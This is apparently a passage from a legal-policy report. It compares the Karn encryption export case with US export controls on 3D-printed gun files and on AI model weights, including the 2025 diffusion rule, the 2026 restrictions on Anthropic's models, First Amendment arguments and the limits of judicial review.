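The Commerce Department had an obvious opportunity to use its reserved power in 1997, when PGP Inc. printed books designed for scanning, but it did not restrict their export. Controlling print would have made the export control harder to evade, but it would also have weakened the government's First Amendment defense. Government lawyers relied on the free export of books to show that the government was not suppressing ideas and that people had other ways to share them.

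### The rule on gun files

The EAR now contains a similar distinction for files that a machine can use to make a gun. Section 734.7 generally removes published software and technology from the regulations, but paragraph (c) keeps certain files under control. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition of the rules as of 13 August 2026, a file remains subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions:

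- It is software or technology for producing a firearm of a controlled type, or the frame or receiver, which is the gun's main structural part.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the Internet in an electronic format, such as AMF, which describes a shape for a 3D printer, or G-code, which directs a machine's movements.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or other equipment that can use it to make the gun or the part.

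As worded, paragraph (c) does not cover the same instructions printed in a book. Its drafters stated the functional test and the medium explicitly, whereas the State Department had drawn its distinction in Karn's case by interpretation.

The rule followed a long dispute over Defense Distributed, a Texas group that published files for a 3D-printed pistol in May 2013. The group withdrew the files after a warning from the State Department, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022). Defense Distributed sued in 2015. An appeals court refused to block the department's restrictions while the case continued, but did not decide whether they violated the First Amendment. The two sides settled in 2018.

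The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, then took over regulating most firearms exports. BIS created paragraph (c) in January 2020, citing national security and foreign policy. A court injunction kept the gun files under the State Department's rules until 26 May 2021, according to a Federal Register notice (2021). BIS's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) rescinded most of the bureau's 2024 firearms changes but did not amend the part of the EAR that contains paragraph (c).

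BIS interprets "ready for insertion" broadly. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) summarises BIS's guidance that the file type does not matter if a program can process the file into executable code capable of producing a controlled firearm. The government had made a similar argument about Karn's disk, since a compiler could convert the source code automatically. Like the control on the disk, the gun-file rule can be circumvented, because someone abroad could turn a printed listing back into a file. Copies of the 2013 pistol design were also already circulating before BIS wrote the rule.

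The main recent court decision on gun files concerns a New Jersey law and does not decide whether paragraph (c) is valid. The law restricts distributing such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and Defense Distributed challenged it on free speech and other grounds. On 12 February 2026, a unanimous panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, in an opinion by Judge Krause (2026). The panel set out a five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment protects code (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the group lost because it had not alleged enough facts to show that its code was expressive.

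Richey assumed that Karn's code was speech and moved on to the government's reasons for controlling it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a challenger must first show that the particular code expresses something. Karn could have pointed to the comments in his source code, but a file containing only instructions for a machine's movements would be harder to defend as speech.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Its lawyers had earlier asked, in the company's *Application for Extension* (2026), whether code should receive First Amendment protection without file-by-file allegations that it is expressive. The Supreme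 Court has since directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 25 September 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

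## What the case shows about controls on AI model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the whole working model, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send prompts, or release an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. US officials have tried to control both the weights and the use of models whose weights stay private, and people on each side have based arguments on the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

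### The rule of January 2025 and the letter of June 2026

BIS first put weights under export control in January 2025, with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest open-weight models, had taken a little over a third of that.

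BIS exempted published weights, however large the model, because it judged that, for now, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have much reason to steal them.

The control depended on publication, not format. Exporting a file of weights required a licence while its developer kept it private, but not once the developer had published it, whether online or on paper. Karn had argued for much the same principle, and by adopting it BIS accepted the loophole that the State Department had tried to close for encryption. In exempting weaker models, BIS also considered what people could already get elsewhere, which President Clinton had refused to do for encryption in 1996.

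Companies never had to comply with the control on weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports the formal repeal, which seems to have come only in November 2026, with a rule on AI chips.

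In the meantime, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export or transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

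Anthropic took the order to cover all use of the models by foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that two weeks later Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. He also said the department could reimpose them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

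Karn's case offers little guidance on remote use of a model, because the book and the disk were both copies of code to be sent abroad. Lutnick's letter cut people off from a model whose weights they never received, and it is doubtful that such remote use counts as an export. Harvard Law Review points out that a user sees only the model's answers, and that BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not release it. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export law and remote use a doubtful fit. He notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access.

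### Whether people can read weights

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported Karn, objected to the June controls. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did, because people need such tools to express themselves. In 2024, a coalition led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had warned the government that export controls on publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment.

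Rozenshtein (2024) answered the coalition in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights serve as instructions to a machine. To illustrate, he set the source code for a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knew a little of the programming language Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers meant.

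Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise compare weights to object code. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They rely mainly on Bernstein's case, which is weak support for a claim about weights because the appeals court's withdrawn opinion left the status of object code undecided.

Karn's own arguments support Rozenshtein's position here. His lawyers relied on the comments in the source code, and a file of weights has none. They did not extend their argument to object code, and weights may be even further from speech than object code, which is at least translated from something a person wrote.

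Rozenshtein considers the objection that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, even though raw seismograph readings are as hard to read as model weights. He replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything. But most people who wanted Karn's disk presumably wanted to run the code too, so this reply alone would not distinguish weights from source code. The stronger difference is that programmers could read the code on the disk.

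EFF's argument concerns people who want to use a model, so it does not depend on anyone reading the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, but he observed in 2024 that most users reached models through the cloud and did not need the weights. In June 2026 the government's order cut off cloud access to two models. His reason for thinking that a control on weights would not harm users therefore does not apply to a control on access.

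Comparing weights to object code also creates a problem for the government under its own regulations. Section 734.13(a)(2) of the EAR treats the release of source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but expressly excludes object code. If weights counted as object code, a company could give them to a foreign engineer in California without making an export. The January 2025 rule avoided this problem by listing weights as technology (the E in 4E091), the release of which section 734.13 does cover.

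These arguments about weights don't mention Karn's case. EFF names no case, and Rozenshtein discusses Bernstein's and Junger's cases and a 2001 decision about code for unlocking DVDs, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Karn's case may be left out because he lost in a trial court, whose opinion binds no other judge. But it counts against the view that winning the argument over speech would free weights from controls. Judge Richey assumed that the code was speech and upheld the control anyway. The appeals court in Corley also accepted that source code was speech, and still upheld an order against distributing the DVD code.

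### What it takes to get a working model

Karn spent 3.5 hours turning 18 printed pages into a working cipher. Nobody could do the same with a printed copy of a large model. The figures below are this report's own calculations. They assume 16 bits for each weight, 3,000 hexadecimal characters on a page, and a scanning rate of about 50 pages an hour, which Nijssen and Schumacher achieved with PGP 5.5.

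| Number of weights | Size of file | Printed pages | Time to scan and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 MB | About 1,300 | About 27 hours |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | About 1.3 million | About 27,000 hours |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | About 93 million | About 1.9 million hours |

A model with a million weights can recognise handwritten digits but can't hold a conversation. Scanning a printed copy of a model with 70 billion weights would take more than 200 years of continuous work. Even if dot patterns held a hundred times as much data on each page, the weights would fill almost a million pages that no person could read.

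In a one-line reply to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, under the same title, Muffett predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. At the density assumed above, a page holds 750 weights, so a T-shirt could carry only a very small model.

The closer counterpart of the book is a published research paper together with its training code. People can read both, and once published they are generally outside the EAR. But producing the weights from them still requires data and a great deal of computing power. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

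Other estimates vary widely. The research group Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at $40 million or $78 million, depending on how one prices the hardware. It projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for its V3 model in 2024, not counting earlier research and experiments.

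Getting from the uncontrolled book to the controlled disk took Karn an afternoon, while getting from published papers to the weights of a large AI model costs at least millions of dollars. The government's argument that the controlled form is easier to use is therefore much stronger for weights than it was for the disk. A foreign laboratory that cannot get the weights may be unable to replace them, even if it has every relevant paper. Many leading models also have no full equivalent of the book, because their developers have not published the training code or data.

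Karn's remark that the work "only need be done once" still applies. If one well-funded laboratory trains a comparable model and publishes the weights, everyone else can use them without paying to train their own. Distillation also avoids the full cost of training, but it produces an imitation of the original model, whereas Karn recovered the code itself.

The government has also tightened controls on the computing power needed for training. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in third countries. The equivalent in Karn's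 case, a control on scanners, would have been hopeless because anyone could buy one. Advanced AI chips are easier to control because they are expensive and come from few suppliers.

### Whether publication ends control

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's publication exemption. The exemption would have been hard to apply to the weights, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without letting anyone download it. The model's answers do not automatically count as published either. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that each answer goes to one user and may contain information that nobody has published.

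Open-weight models fit the exemption much better, and a control on them would be hard to enforce anyway. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, but nobody could have done that to the copies of Part Five in bookshops or the files on the Italian server that Karn found.

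But a government that can cut off one model may still fail to keep foreigners from getting the same abilities. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him. Anthropic maintained that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Karn made a similar argument about his disk, but he only had to show that the same code was already online. Deciding whether two AI models are equally dangerous takes testing, and testers may disagree about the results.

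The exemption for published weights also depends on a regulation that BIS can amend, as it has already done to exclude certain gun files. Excluding weights too could deter American developers from releasing new models, but it would not remove copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

### What a court could review

Since 2018 the EAR have been based on the Export Control Reform Act, not on the statute that had let Karn renew his claim that the distinction was arbitrary. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review do not apply to functions carried out under the 2018 act. Someone who brought Karn's claim against BIS today would therefore face the same obstacle to judicial review that Karn faced in Judge Richey's court in 1996.

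A challenger can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, or that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them. The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce Department trade blacklist. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and decided that it probably could not.

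The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026 and asked a judge to vacate Lutnick's order. Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had also asked whether he had skipped the public notice that the act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters did not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive, S&P Global (2026) reported.

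No court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Karn's case had ended in much the same way.

Courts have also ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a dispute that was not about export law. A California judge called the decision "unlawful retaliation" in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The California judge was willing to examine whether the security threat was real, which Richey had refused to do.

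The encryption cases may help critics of AI controls more on procedure than on whether weights are speech. Judge Patel faulted encryption licensing for lacking deadlines and standards. Lutnick's order was to last "until further notice", and he published no standard for lifting it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with proper safeguards even if the First Amendment applies. However, the Export Control Reform Act rules out ordinary judicial review, so Congress would have to change the law to provide that safeguard.
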